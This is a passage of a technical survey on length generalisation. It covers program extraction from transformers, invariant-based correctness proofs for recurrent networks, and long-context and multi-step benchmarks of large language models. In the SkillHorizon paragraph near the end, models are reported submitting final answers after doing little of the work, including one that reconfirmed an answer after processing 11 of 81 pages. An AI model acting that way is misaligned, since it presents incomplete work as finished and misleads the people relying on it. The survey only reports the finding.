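Another approach is to extract a program that can look back over the whole input, as a transformer can. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts such programs from a specially designed Discrete Transformer. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract them from ordinary trained transformers modelled on GPT-2. They wanted to know whether transformers that handle longer inputs do so by running short programs, as the RASP-L conjecture suggests.

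Their programs are in D-RASP, a version of RASP with four main operations:

| Operation | What it computes | Corresponding part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | a score for each pair of positions | queries and keys |
| aggregate | a weighted average over the positions so far, with weights from the scores by softmax | attention head |
| element_wise_op | a function applied separately at each position | feed-forward network |
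| project | a score for each possible next symbol | output layer |

A program starts with two variables, "token", which records the symbol at each position, and "pos", which records the position's number.

The translation starts from the vector entering the first layer, which is the sum of a symbol part and a position part. An attention score multiplies two such vectors, so it splits into four products: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each product becomes a "select" with its own matrix. The rows and columns of these matrices stand for symbols or positions, so a person can read them, unlike the network's original weights. The weighted average likewise splits into an average of symbols and an average of positions. Huang and colleagues repeat this layer by layer and prove that, under one assumption, the resulting program gives exactly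 the same outputs as the transformer.

The assumption concerns layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the result is no longer a sum of separate contributions from the vector's parts. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor with negligible effect on the network's answers. For each trained network, they fit these constants and check how often the answers stay the same. If the answers change too often, the method cannot produce a program.

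The first program is usually far too long to read. A network with one layer of four attention heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616 lines. Each head makes its own averaged copy of every existing variable, so four heads turn 2 variables into 10. The feed-forward network is then split into a separate function for each variable, which doubles the number of variables to 20. Each further layer multiplies that number by ten. Every pair of variables also needs its own "select" in every head, which accounts for about 16 million lines in the fourth layer alone.

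### Pruning the program

To find the lines that matter, Huang and colleagues give each connection in the network a gate that can replace the signal passing through it with a learned constant, so that the connection no longer carries information about the input. They set all the gates together by gradient descent, with an objective that penalises the number of open gates and any difference between the output probabilities of the pruned and original networks. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole heads and feed-forward networks, each of which stands for many lines, and expand only what is left.

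The researchers then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple primitives from a library. One primitive selects positions with the same symbol as the current position, another selects the position just before the current one, and a third keeps only the largest entry of a vector. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the "select" operations, 30% of the "project" operations and 19% of the feed-forward functions. The other matrices remain learned tables of numbers, simplified where possible. The researchers interpret the other functions by examining their outputs on sample inputs.

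They judge the result by its match accuracy, the percentage of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts in training. They vary the penalty on open gates to get programs of different lengths, and choose the shortest with a match accuracy of at least 90%. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, both the 56-line and the 16-million-line programs shrank to the same three lines. These compute the share of each letter, use the shares as scores, and choose the letter with the highest score.

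### A four-line program for nested brackets

One of the extracted programs deals with brackets, written as a for opening and b for closing, that must balance and may be nested at most four deep. At each position, the network has to say which of three things may come next: an a, a b or the end of the string. A special start marker precedes each string. With the variables renamed, the program is:

1. `shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)`. The list of scores is empty, so all positions so far get equal weight. The result is the share of start markers, a's and b's.
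2. `scores = element_wise_op(shares)`. A learned function turns the shares into a score for each possible continuation.
3. `logits = project(inp=scores, op=(inp==out))`. This line passes the scores on unchanged.
4. `prediction = sigmoid(logits)`. The sigmoid function maps each score to a number between 0 and 1, and the program allows a continuation if its score is positive.

The start marker occurs exactly once, so subtracting the share of b's from the share of a's and dividing by the marker's share gives the number of open brackets. Huang and colleagues conclude from sample inputs that the function in line 2 allows an a if fewer than four brackets are open, a b if at least one is open, and the end if none are open.

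| String so far | Shares of marker, a, b | Open brackets | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | a, end |
| aab | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| aaaa | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | b |
| aaaabbbb | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 0 | a, end |

If line 2 follows these rules exactly, the program is correct at every length, because the rules allow exactly the continuations that keep the number of open brackets between 0 and 4, and allow the string to end only when that number is 0. Judging whether a string is valid requires checking the program's answer at every position, not just the last. For example, after the invalid string ba the counts of a and b are equal, so the program allows the string to end, but it had already ruled out b at the first position.

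The same four lines apply to strings of different lengths. Earlier interpretability methods usually produce a circuit, a graph of the network components that matter for a task. Huang and colleagues point out that a circuit generally applies only to inputs of one length and pattern, which makes it less useful for studying length generalisation.

### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols, tested them on lengths 51 to 150, and measured the match on random inputs of up to 150 symbols. They counted a network as length-generalising if its accuracy on lengths 101 to 150 was at least 90%.

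| Networks | Length-generalising: program found | Length-generalising: no program | Others: program found | Others: no program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 13 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 17 formal languages | 9 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The separation on the algorithmic tasks is striking, but ten of the 18 failures were copies of two networks saved before training finished. On the formal languages, the five length-generalising networks that yielded no program all had 100% accuracy in every range of lengths. They depended on the original layer normalisation, so the method's assumption did not hold for them. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a network will fail on longer inputs.

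Across ten networks trained from different seeds on each of eight tasks, those that yielded programs were not always those that generalised to longer inputs. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, two of the ten networks yielded programs although none generalised. When the task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs.

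The contrast might partly reflect the choice of test lengths. If a network fails on inputs longer than 50 symbols, a program that matches it on those inputs must reproduce its mistakes, which may follow no simple rule. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but poor on lengths 101 to 150, and compared them with programs only up to length 50. They could now reduce three of the networks to programs, but still not the other three. The three networks' programs would not match them on longer inputs, where layer normalisation begins to matter. A readable program that matches a network on short inputs can therefore be as misleading about longer inputs as a passed length test.

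Networks can also reach the same answers in different ways. After 3,300 training steps, one network trained to copy strings without repeated pairs compared neighbouring symbols through attention alone. After further training, it used a feed-forward network to combine three symbols at a time, although its accuracy had hardly changed. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a result that a circuit can be compatible with several algorithms and an algorithm with several circuits. Several programs may therefore fit the network on the tested lengths but disagree on longer inputs.

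### What a 90% match leaves open

These results are good evidence that small transformers that handle longer inputs often use a short, general procedure. For an individual network, a program is also better evidence than a test score, because the interventions show which parts of the network its answers depend on. But with a 90% match, the program and the network can disagree on one input in ten, and a single error would make it false that the network handles inputs of any length.

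In the sorting task, for example, the network was 100% accurate on lengths 51 to 150 and 97.8% accurate on shorter inputs, but the final program sorted 90% of inputs correctly, so it leaves out something that the network does. In two other cases, the last simplifications lowered the match below the threshold, to 80% and 86%. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which replaces single attention heads in language models with programs, finds that a poorer match goes with a larger increase in prediction error.

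Random sampling also leaves out the rare inputs that are most likely to cause errors. Huang and colleagues' network scored 100% in every range of lengths on a language of strings over 0, 1 and 2 in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0. They suggest this may be because, unlike earlier researchers, they did not build a deliberately hard test set.

Some extracted programs cannot run on inputs longer than the network's maximum context. The program for strings with an even number of a's finds the position of the start marker and compares it with the current position through a learned function. It matched the network it was extracted from on all sampled inputs. But the program represents positions with "pos", which has one entry for each position up to the maximum context, so neither the program nor the network is defined beyond that length.

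Programs without "pos" have no such limit, but comparing them with the target can be harder than comparing two automata. Huang and colleagues prove that a class of these programs, with rounded averages and restricted matrix entries, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary C-RASP program accepts at least one string, no algorithm can check every such program against its target. A proof by hand is usually easy for a four-line program.

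It is harder to show that the network follows the program. The rules that the researchers read from the bracket program handle inputs of every length, but the network behind it does not. It was 100% accurate up to length 100 but only 98.3% accurate on lengths 101 to 150. The learned function in line 2 makes such errors likely. As strings get longer, the marker's share approaches 0 and the shares of a and b each approach one half, both for a balanced string and for a string with one open bracket. The function is continuous, so its scores for "end" on the two strings approach the same value. Unless that value is zero, both scores eventually have the same sign, and one of the two answers is wrong.

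For example, suppose the score for "end" is half the marker's share, minus the difference between the shares of a's and b's, plus a small leftover constant of 0.004. With one bracket open after n symbols, the score is 0.004 − 0.5/(n + 1). The score is correctly negative up to n = 123, but at n = 125 it becomes positive and the program wrongly allows the string to end. A tester who has extracted such a program can measure the leftover constant in the real network, estimate where the errors will begin, and test strings of about that length with exactly one open bracket.

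## Proving that the network is correct at every length

The extracted machine is easy to check, but the network has matched it only on a sample of inputs. An inductive invariant can be used to prove that the two match at every length. The parity machine is correct because its state always matches the parity of the 1s read so far, and the network needs a similar condition that relates its numbers to the machine's state.

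### From states to regions

To state such a condition, the researcher gives each state of the automaton a region, which is a set of vectors that the network may hold while the automaton is in that state. The network then agrees with the automaton on every string if three conditions hold:

1. The network's initial vector lies in the region of the start state.
2. For every state and every symbol, the update rule takes every vector in the state's region to a vector in the region of the next state.
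3. On every vector in a state's region, the network gives the same answer as the automaton does in that state.

The first condition puts the network's vector in the region of the automaton's starting state before any symbols are read. By the second condition, if the vector is in the region of the automaton's current state, it will be in the region of the next state after the network reads any symbol. By induction, the vector is in the right region after a string of any length, so the third condition guarantees the right answer.

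An automaton with m states and s symbols needs m × s checks of the second kind, however long the strings are. Extraction methods check similar transitions, but only for one or a few vectors from each group. The proof must cover every vector in the region, including those that no string produces. Anselmi's proofs for small adding networks have this form.

### The repaired parity network

The leaky parity network loses a tenth of a percent of its single state number h at every step, and it first fails at length 693. The repaired version keeps the leak but pushes h back towards 0 or 1 each time:

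h′ = 2 × 0.999 × |h − x| − 0.5, clipped to between 0 and 1

Clipping replaces a negative result with 0 and a result above 1 with 1, which takes two more ReLU units. As before, h starts at 0, and the network outputs "odd" if h ends above 0.5. When the symbol is 0, h moves towards 0 if it is below about 0.501 and towards 1 if it is above, so small errors shrink instead of adding up.

Let the region for "even" be 0 to 0.2 and the region for "odd" be 0.8 to 1. The four checks are as follows:

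| Region of h | Symbol x | Distance from h to x | Result before clipping | h′ | Region required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.5 to −0.1004 | 0 | even |
| even | 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 1.0984 to 1.498 | 1 | odd |
| odd | 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 1.0984 to 1.498 | 1 | odd |
| odd | 1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.5 to −0.1004 | 0 | even |

Only the two ends of each range need to be calculated, because the result rises steadily with the distance. All four checks succeed. The starting value 0 lies in the even region, every value in that region is below 0.5, and every value in the odd region is above 0.5. The network therefore computes parity on strings of any length.

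The checks also leave room for rounding error. Even if the result before clipping were off by as much as 0.298 at every step, h′ would still land in the right region. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding error in one step is less than a millionth. The proof therefore holds for any reasonable arithmetic and any order of operations, so the claim about this network doesn't have to specify them exactly.

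Because of the clipping, h only takes the values 0 and 1. Extraction with a tolerance of zero would also have found these two states, and that would have been a proof. Regions are needed when the state never settles on exact values, as with smooth functions such as tanh, or when the same network has to run on different hardware.

### Why no regions work for the leaky network

With the same regions, two of the four checks fail for the leaky network, whose rule is h′ = 0.999 × |h − x|. When h is in the odd region and the next symbol is 0, h′ lies between 0.7992 and 0.999, so it can fall just below the odd region. The check for h in the even region and a next symbol of 1 fails by the same amount. The two checks that lead to the even region succeed because the leak moves h towards 0.

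Making the odd region slightly larger would not solve the problem. The region must contain 0.999, because the string 1 leads there. If it contains a value, it must also contain 0.999 times that value, because a 0 leaves the parity unchanged. It must therefore contain every positive integer power of 0.999, including 0.999⁶⁹³. The network answers "even" on that value, which contradicts the third condition.

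A researcher might take the regions from extraction and enlarge them whenever a check fails. On strings of up to nine symbols, the leaky network's odd values lie between 0.990 and 0.999. Each check lowers the bottom of this region by a tenth of a percent, so it reaches the threshold after about 680 rounds. The researcher would probably notice the trend much earlier, and could then test a 1 followed by several hundred zeros.

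A failed check doesn't show that the network is wrong. The vector that leaves the region may be one that no string produces, and different regions might work. If the network matches the automaton on every string, suitable regions always exist. Each state's region can consist of exactly the vectors that the network reaches while the automaton is in that state. But these sets are difficult to describe and check.

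For a network this small, a computer can list the reachable pairs. It starts with the pair "h = 0, even", follows each symbol to a new pair, and continues until it finds a wrong answer or no new pairs appear. For the repaired network, the search ends with two pairs. For the leaky network with 32-bit numbers, there are at most about 2.1 billion pairs, which take up less than 300 megabytes at one bit each. Searching strings in order of length would reveal the error at length 693. Unlike the proof with regions, such a search covers only the particular arithmetic that the computer used. It is also infeasible for networks with much larger states.

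### Searching for invariants automatically

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) automated the search for invariants in recurrent networks with ReLU units. Earlier verification tools made one copy of the network for each time step and analysed the copies as a single large network, which became impractical for more than a few steps. With an invariant, the tool has to examine only one step. It checks whether any state that satisfies the invariant can, with a permitted input, lead to a state that violates it. If none can, the invariant holds.

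Their simplest example has one unit that stores a running total. At each step it adds an input between −3 and 3, and replaces a negative total with 0. The aim is to prove that the total stays below 16 for five steps. The candidate invariant is that the total before step t is at most 3(t − 1). This is true before step 1, when the total is 0. If it is true before step t, the total after that step is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it is also true before step t + 1. After five steps the total is therefore at most 15.

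The program finds the number 3 automatically. It tries a growth rate, raises it if the resulting bound is not an invariant, and lowers it if the bound is an invariant but too weak to prove the property. When several units feed into each other, changing one rate can invalidate the bounds on the others, so a separate optimisation program chooses all the rates together.

Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each. They wanted to show that small changes to a recording would not move the runner-up speaker into first place. The method proved this for 1,919 of 2,850 queries, and the other 931 remained undecided. On a smaller network, it took 2.5 seconds to answer a query covering 180 steps, while the earlier tool had not finished after 24 hours.

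These proofs do not cover inputs of every length, because each query had a maximum number of steps, between 2 and 20 in the main experiment. The recordings were also fixed vectors repeated at every step. The bounds grow with time, and Jacoby and colleagues could generally prove less as the number of steps increased.

The leaky parity network's error grows by at most 0.001 per step, so after t symbols it is at most 0.001t. This invariant proves that the network is correct up to length 499, and the tighter bound from earlier, 1 − 0.999ᵗ, proves it up to length 692. Neither can prove that the network is correct at every length, because that requires a bound that stays below 0.5 for all t.

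### Networks built to stay stable

Omlin and Giles instead chose the weights so that suitable regions must exist. Their construction turns any finite automaton into a recurrent network with one unit for each state and one more for the answer. The unit for the current state should have a value near 1, and the other state units should be near 0. The network multiplies each unit's value by the incoming symbol's signal, so different symbols can switch on different connections. Most weights are 0, and the rest are H or −H, where H is a number the designer chooses.

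The units use a sigmoid, which never quite reaches 0 or 1. Each unit that should be off therefore sends out a weak signal, and these signals might accumulate on long strings. Omlin and Giles prove by induction that they stay below a fixed limit if H is large enough. In the worst case, a unit receives weak signals from n units, all as strong as possible. If their strength is x at one step, the strength at the next is at most

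f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(H(1 − 2nx)/2))

The proof starts from x = 0 and applies f repeatedly. For H = 8 and n = 2, the bound rises from 0 to 0.018, 0.024 and 0.026, then levels off just below 0.028, where f(x) = x. Weak signals therefore never exceed that value, however long the string is. A similar calculation shows that the strong signal stays above 0.97. With n = 4 and the same H, the bound passes one half at the sixth step and then approaches 1, so the designer has to choose a larger H.

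They also built a network from a random automaton with 100 states and tested it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. It made no errors once H was above 6.3, which showed that the worst-case calculation is often stricter than necessary. The test alone could not have shown that the network handles longer strings. A related paper, *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996), reports that nearly the same H was enough for random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. It also reports unusual automata for which H had to grow with the number of states, as the theory predicts.

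Their result shows that a smooth network can follow an automaton for ever, but training may not produce one that does. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) found that adding a little noise during training helps. Training compensated for the noise by moving the units towards the flat ends of their activation function, and the network's vectors formed separate clusters. Disturbed vectors returned to their original clusters. This is experimental evidence, not a proof, but well-separated clusters with this stability are good candidates for the regions that a proof needs.

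### Recursive neural programs

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, gave what they describe as the first proofs that neural networks trained to run programs were correct on inputs of any length. They reset the state to zero so often that it could not drift, rather than finding regions that contain a drifting state.

"Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion" uses the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which an LSTM performs a task by calling small programs. At each step, the LSTM receives the contents of a few scratchpad cells and outputs the next program to call, for example one that writes a digit or moves a pointer. Ordinary code carries out these basic operations. The LSTM is trained on records of correct runs that list every call.

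In the original version, the program for addition loops over the columns, and the LSTM keeps its state throughout. Cai and colleagues changed the training records so that the program processes one column and then calls itself on the rest. Every call starts with the LSTM's state at zero. The number of steps within one call has a fixed limit, so the LSTM can receive only finitely many different sequences of observations, however long the numbers are. If it outputs the right next step for all of them, induction over the steps of the run shows that it never makes a mistake.

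The set of these sequences has to be complete. For addition, the researchers worked out by hand which problems would cover it. For the other tasks, they derived the possible observations and generated random inputs until every observation was covered. They ran the trained networks on these inputs and compared every step with the correct program's.

| Task | Training records | Inputs needed for the proof | Conditions |
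|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, with up to 3 digits | 20,181 sums | both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros |
| Bubble sort | 3, with 6 or 7 elements | one array of 10 elements | the network sees which of two elements is larger, but not the elements |
| Topological sort | 6, with 5 or 7 vertices | 73 graphs | the graph has no directed cycles |
| Quicksort | 4, with 5 elements | one array of 10 elements | the network sees only the results of comparisons |

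(A topological sort orders the vertices of a graph so that every arrow points forwards.) One array can be enough because a sorting network of this kind receives only a few yes-or-no facts at a time, and sorting ten well-chosen elements produces every combination of these facts that could arise in a longer array.

All the networks in the table passed. The versions of addition with and without recursion were both correct on every tested length up to 5,000 digits, so a length test could not distinguish them, but only the recursive version had a proof. For the bubble sort in the table, the difference also appeared in tests, where accuracy without recursion fell from 87% on arrays of seven elements to 7% on arrays of eight.

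The guarantee also requires that the ordinary code be correct and that the set of observations include every one that can occur. Cai and colleagues abandoned an earlier version of quicksort that had generalised just as well in tests, because its additional functions and observations made it too hard to work out that set. They also note that the method doesn't work for inputs such as images of digits, where the number of possible observations is enormous or infinite. The networks didn't discover recursion by themselves, since the training records contained it.

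### Proofs about trained models in 2026

This method is harder to apply to transformers because they have no fixed-size state to divide into regions. In transformers that count by averaging, such as the one behind the four-line bracket program, the margin between right and wrong answers also shrinks as the string grows. Two proofs published in 2026 avoid both problems by restricting what passes from one step to the next.

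*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) applies the idea behind the recursive programs to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a pretrained model that reads images and text. The model does arithmetic on a drawn sheet, as a pupil would on paper. At each step it receives only the name of the operation and three cells of the sheet, so its output depends on nothing else. It outputs a digit and, where the operation needs them, a carry or borrow and the next operation. Ordinary code writes these on the sheet and moves to the next cells.

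Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division require 2,446 different views in all. Mohsenvand proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that a model that gets all of them right is right at every step of every calculation, provided the code never shows it any other view. The model got only 12 right before extra training and all 2,446 afterwards, so it learned nearly all of these steps from that training.

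The check takes three and a half minutes on a laptop, and it covers cases that long test inputs can miss. Addition has 242 views, but nine test sums of 4 to 1,024 digits used only 202 of them, so they would have missed an error on any of the other 40.

The proof also accounts for rounding. In every view, the model scored the correct output at least 3.02 higher than any other, so the correct output would still have the highest score if different hardware changed every score by less than 1.51. Processing several views together changed no score by more than 1.09 in the random combinations tested, but other combinations could change scores by more. Storing an earlier version of the model in 4-bit numbers caused larger changes, turning some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9. A new device therefore needs the full check, but by default the software repeats it only for the tenth of the views with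 the smallest leads.

The claim of correctness at every length is about the language model and the code together, not the model's ability to add long numbers by itself. The code arranges the problem on the sheet, moves the view and, for division, controls the outer loop. The Lean proof does not cover that code or the standard arithmetic procedures it follows.

Mohsenvand also proves that the restriction to three cells matters. If each step can read all the earlier steps, as when a language model writes out its reasoning, then for every finite set of tests there is a model that passes them all and fails on a longer run. In the example, an attention head adds a disturbance that grows with the number of steps and becomes large enough to change the answer only in runs longer than the longest test. This model is another version of the rival machine that gives the same answers as the target up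 to length N. Tests alone therefore cannot certify such models, but a proof could still use their weights.

A second proof concerns a small trained network that works alongside a language model. The language model reads statements about who is whose parent, and the network decides whether one person is another's ancestor. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained the network on up to 16 statements at a time. For each pair of names, the network keeps three bits, which it updates by looking for a third name that connects the two. It uses exact yes-or-no tests instead of weighted averages, so adding more statements does not dilute the result, and the update rule can be written as a finite table.

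Two finite checks of this table cover any number of statements. One shows that the network never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no". The other shows that it finds every chain of ancestors within the number of rounds it is allowed. Of 28 training runs, 23 learned the task, and the checks proved all 23 correct. Lean confirmed nine of these proofs. The proofs assume that the language model has read the statements correctly, that nobody is their own ancestor and that each question names two different people.

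The checks rejected the five networks that had not learned the task. One of them would have been easy to misjudge, because with unlimited rounds it was right on all 3,000 random sets of statements. But it needed two rounds for every link in a chain, and with the permitted number of rounds it was already wrong on chains of four.

### The cost of checking regions

For a recurrent network with a large state, each region check can take a lot of computation. The method that needs the least calculates a range for every number separately, as in the table for the repaired parity network, but it loses information about how the numbers are related. If two numbers between 0 and 1 are always equal, their difference is always 0, but the separate ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. After a few layers, the calculated range may be so wide that the check fails even though the network is correct.

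Exact methods avoid this, but Jacoby and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple feed-forward networks. In the worst case, the running time of known methods grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

The number of checks can also become a problem. Tracking the order of five objects when neighbours change places requires an automaton with 120 states and four symbols, and therefore 480 checks. Ten objects require more than 3.6 million states and nine symbols, and therefore about 33 million checks.

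No finite automaton can perform some tasks, such as recognising aⁿbⁿ. A network has to count to do this, so the invariant must cover infinitely many counts. It could state, for example, that a memory cell always equals the number of a's minus the number of b's. One can prove this with algebra if each symbol changes the cell by exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the claim also needs a limit on the count. If an LSTM's steps up and down differ slightly in size, the invariant is false even on short inputs.

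When a proof about the network would take too much computation, researchers sometimes verify an automaton extracted from it instead. Wang and colleagues used extracted automata to judge whether a slightly altered string should keep its classification, and measured how well the automata matched the networks on test sets. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, extract automata that can also store and compare numbers. They can check exactly, with no limit on length, whether small changes to a sequence would alter such an automaton's answer. As they point out, the guarantee for the network is only statistical, because they compare the network with the automaton on random samples.

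### General undecidability and a single network

Several theorems limit what any general method for verifying transformers can do. They concern whether a transformer accepts at least one string, a question that a general method for comparing transformers with their targets would answer.

Yang and colleagues summarise the results, which depend on the type of attention. Sälzer and colleagues proved in 2025 that no algorithm can answer the question for all transformers whose attention averages over the highest-scoring positions and whose precision grows slowly with input length. In 2026 they proved the same for transformers that give all positions equal weight. An algorithm exists if each attention head reads exactly one position, but Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size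 of the transformer. The theorem about C-RASP programs is stronger than the two by Sälzer and colleagues because it applies to a more restricted class. Searching for invariants is also undecidable in general.

The undecidability theorems rule out a procedure that works for every network in a class, but a researcher verifying one network can use its particular features, such as the clipping in the repaired parity network or the start marker in the four-line bracket program.

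*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes one fixed network that can simulate every Turing machine by repeatedly processing its own output with unlimited precision. No algorithm can decide for every input whether the simulated machine will eventually stop, but the paper proves by induction that the network carries out every step of every simulation correctly. The network's numbers encode the machine's starting configuration, and if they encode its configuration after t steps, they also encode it after t + 1.

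If correctness is undecidable for a class of networks, some correct networks in that class have no proof of correctness in a given formal system. Suppose every correct network did have one. Then one could search through all possible proofs and, at the same time, search through all strings for a wrong answer. One of the searches would always succeed, so together they would decide which networks are correct, which is impossible. The argument doesn't identify the unprovable networks, and it gives no reason to think that trained networks are among them. If a search for a proof fails, the network may be wrong, it may be correct but unprovable in that system, or the researcher may not have found the right invariant yet.

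## What can be claimed about large language models

The proofs so far cover small networks, or a larger model that ordinary code limits to a few thousand possible inputs. These methods can't handle a large language model working by itself. Huang and colleagues' translation of a four-layer transformer had 16 million lines before pruning. The strongest language models are far larger, and their makers don't publish the weights. A researcher can still state the claim exactly and test it.

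The claim that a large language model handles inputs of any length is usually false, because the model has a limited context window. This window is the greatest number of tokens (short pieces of text, such as a word or a few digits) that the model can handle at one time, including those it writes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a window of 1 million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is too small to hold two numbers of five million digits each.

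A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so every input has some chance of producing a wrong answer unless the software excludes unlikely tokens.

A claim worth testing therefore includes a length bound, an error rate, the model version, the prompt, the output limit and any tools the model may use. It also needs a definition of length, which may mean digits in a number, steps in a task or tokens of context. A sum of two 100-digit numbers has 100 columns, but the numbers take up only about 70 tokens if each token holds up to three digits. A long archive may fill the whole context window, while a question about one sentence in it may need only one step.

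### The context window and the reliable length

Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, warn that a model that accepts long inputs may still use them badly. One common check is MRCR, a retrieval test. In its eight-needle version, the model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long conversation.

*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a limit on input length hid a weakness on this kind of test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 looked nearly perfect, but its results stopped at 256,000 tokens, the limit of its context window. GPT-5.4, which had a window of a million tokens, scored only 36.6% on inputs of between 512,000 and a million tokens.

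Those results date from March 2026. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% in the same range and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. On inputs half as long, the two models scored 91.5% and 100%. A limit measured on one model can therefore be out of date within months, but even the best of these models was slightly less accurate near the end of its window.

Finding a passage is also easier than most of what people do with long documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points, though one lost nothing. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points and more often invented answers about things the documents didn't contain.

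### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two random numbers and write just the answer, with 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Even where a model made no errors at some length, 100 sums would only bound its error rate at that length to about 3%.

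Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors and about 90% of the other two models' errors. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted by a few places. In a close carry error, it carries from a column that adds to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds to 10.

Close carry errors looked roughly independent. If a model makes one with probability p in each close column, it gets through n close columns without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them and a 1,000-digit sum has about 200. With p = 1%, a model that made no other errors would get 86% of the 75-digit sums right, but only 13% of the 1,000-digit sums.

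GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. A tester who tried only 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overestimated its accuracy.

### How many steps a model can carry out

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words and a dictionary that gives each word a whole number between −99 and 99. It has to add up the numbers for the words in the list, and each word counts as one step. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

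If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake, then t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p

With p = 99.9% and s = 50%, H is 693, the length at which the leaky parity network first fails. The formula can also convert the measured lengths to a stricter standard:

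| Model | Steps at 80% success (measured) | Steps at 99% success (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 5 |

A "reliable length" means little without its success rate. The calculated column is only a rough guide because its assumption of constant accuracy often fails. When models answered one word at a time without writing out their reasoning, their accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation and found that this made further mistakes more likely. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this weakness.

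Errors need not accumulate if the system guards against them. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that carried out MD5, a standard checksum algorithm, in 196 tool calls that depended on one another. At 99% accuracy per step, only 14% of such runs would succeed. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers had the model repeat basic operations and kept the most common result.

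Long tasks can also fail because the model stops before finishing the work. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6% of tasks with a workload of 64,000 tokens but 8.1% of those with a million. It increasingly submitted final answers after doing little of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem, and in one task it submitted its answer after processing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. When the system asked for confirmation, it submitted again without doing more work. Its accuracy on individual steps would not have predicted that it would stop early.

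### Separating depth from length

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested language models on chains of logical deduction. Each problem lists facts and rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and asks whether a given statement follows from them. The depth is the number of rules in the longest chain from the statement back to a fact. Each even depth from 0 to 22 had 100 statements that followed and 100 that did not, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

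All eight models did well on shallow problems, but most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate until depth 12 and dropped sharply between 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 did best, but its accuracy fell to 67% at depth 20. The deepest problems had a median of 62,000 tokens, well within every model's context window.

Deeper problems were also longer, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which questions of different depths shared the same facts and rules, about 2,600 tokens in all. The average accuracy of four open models still fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10, so extra steps lowered accuracy even when the length was fixed. Extra text also lowered accuracy, since the same models had scored 99.1% on the original depth-0 problems, which had only 133 tokens.

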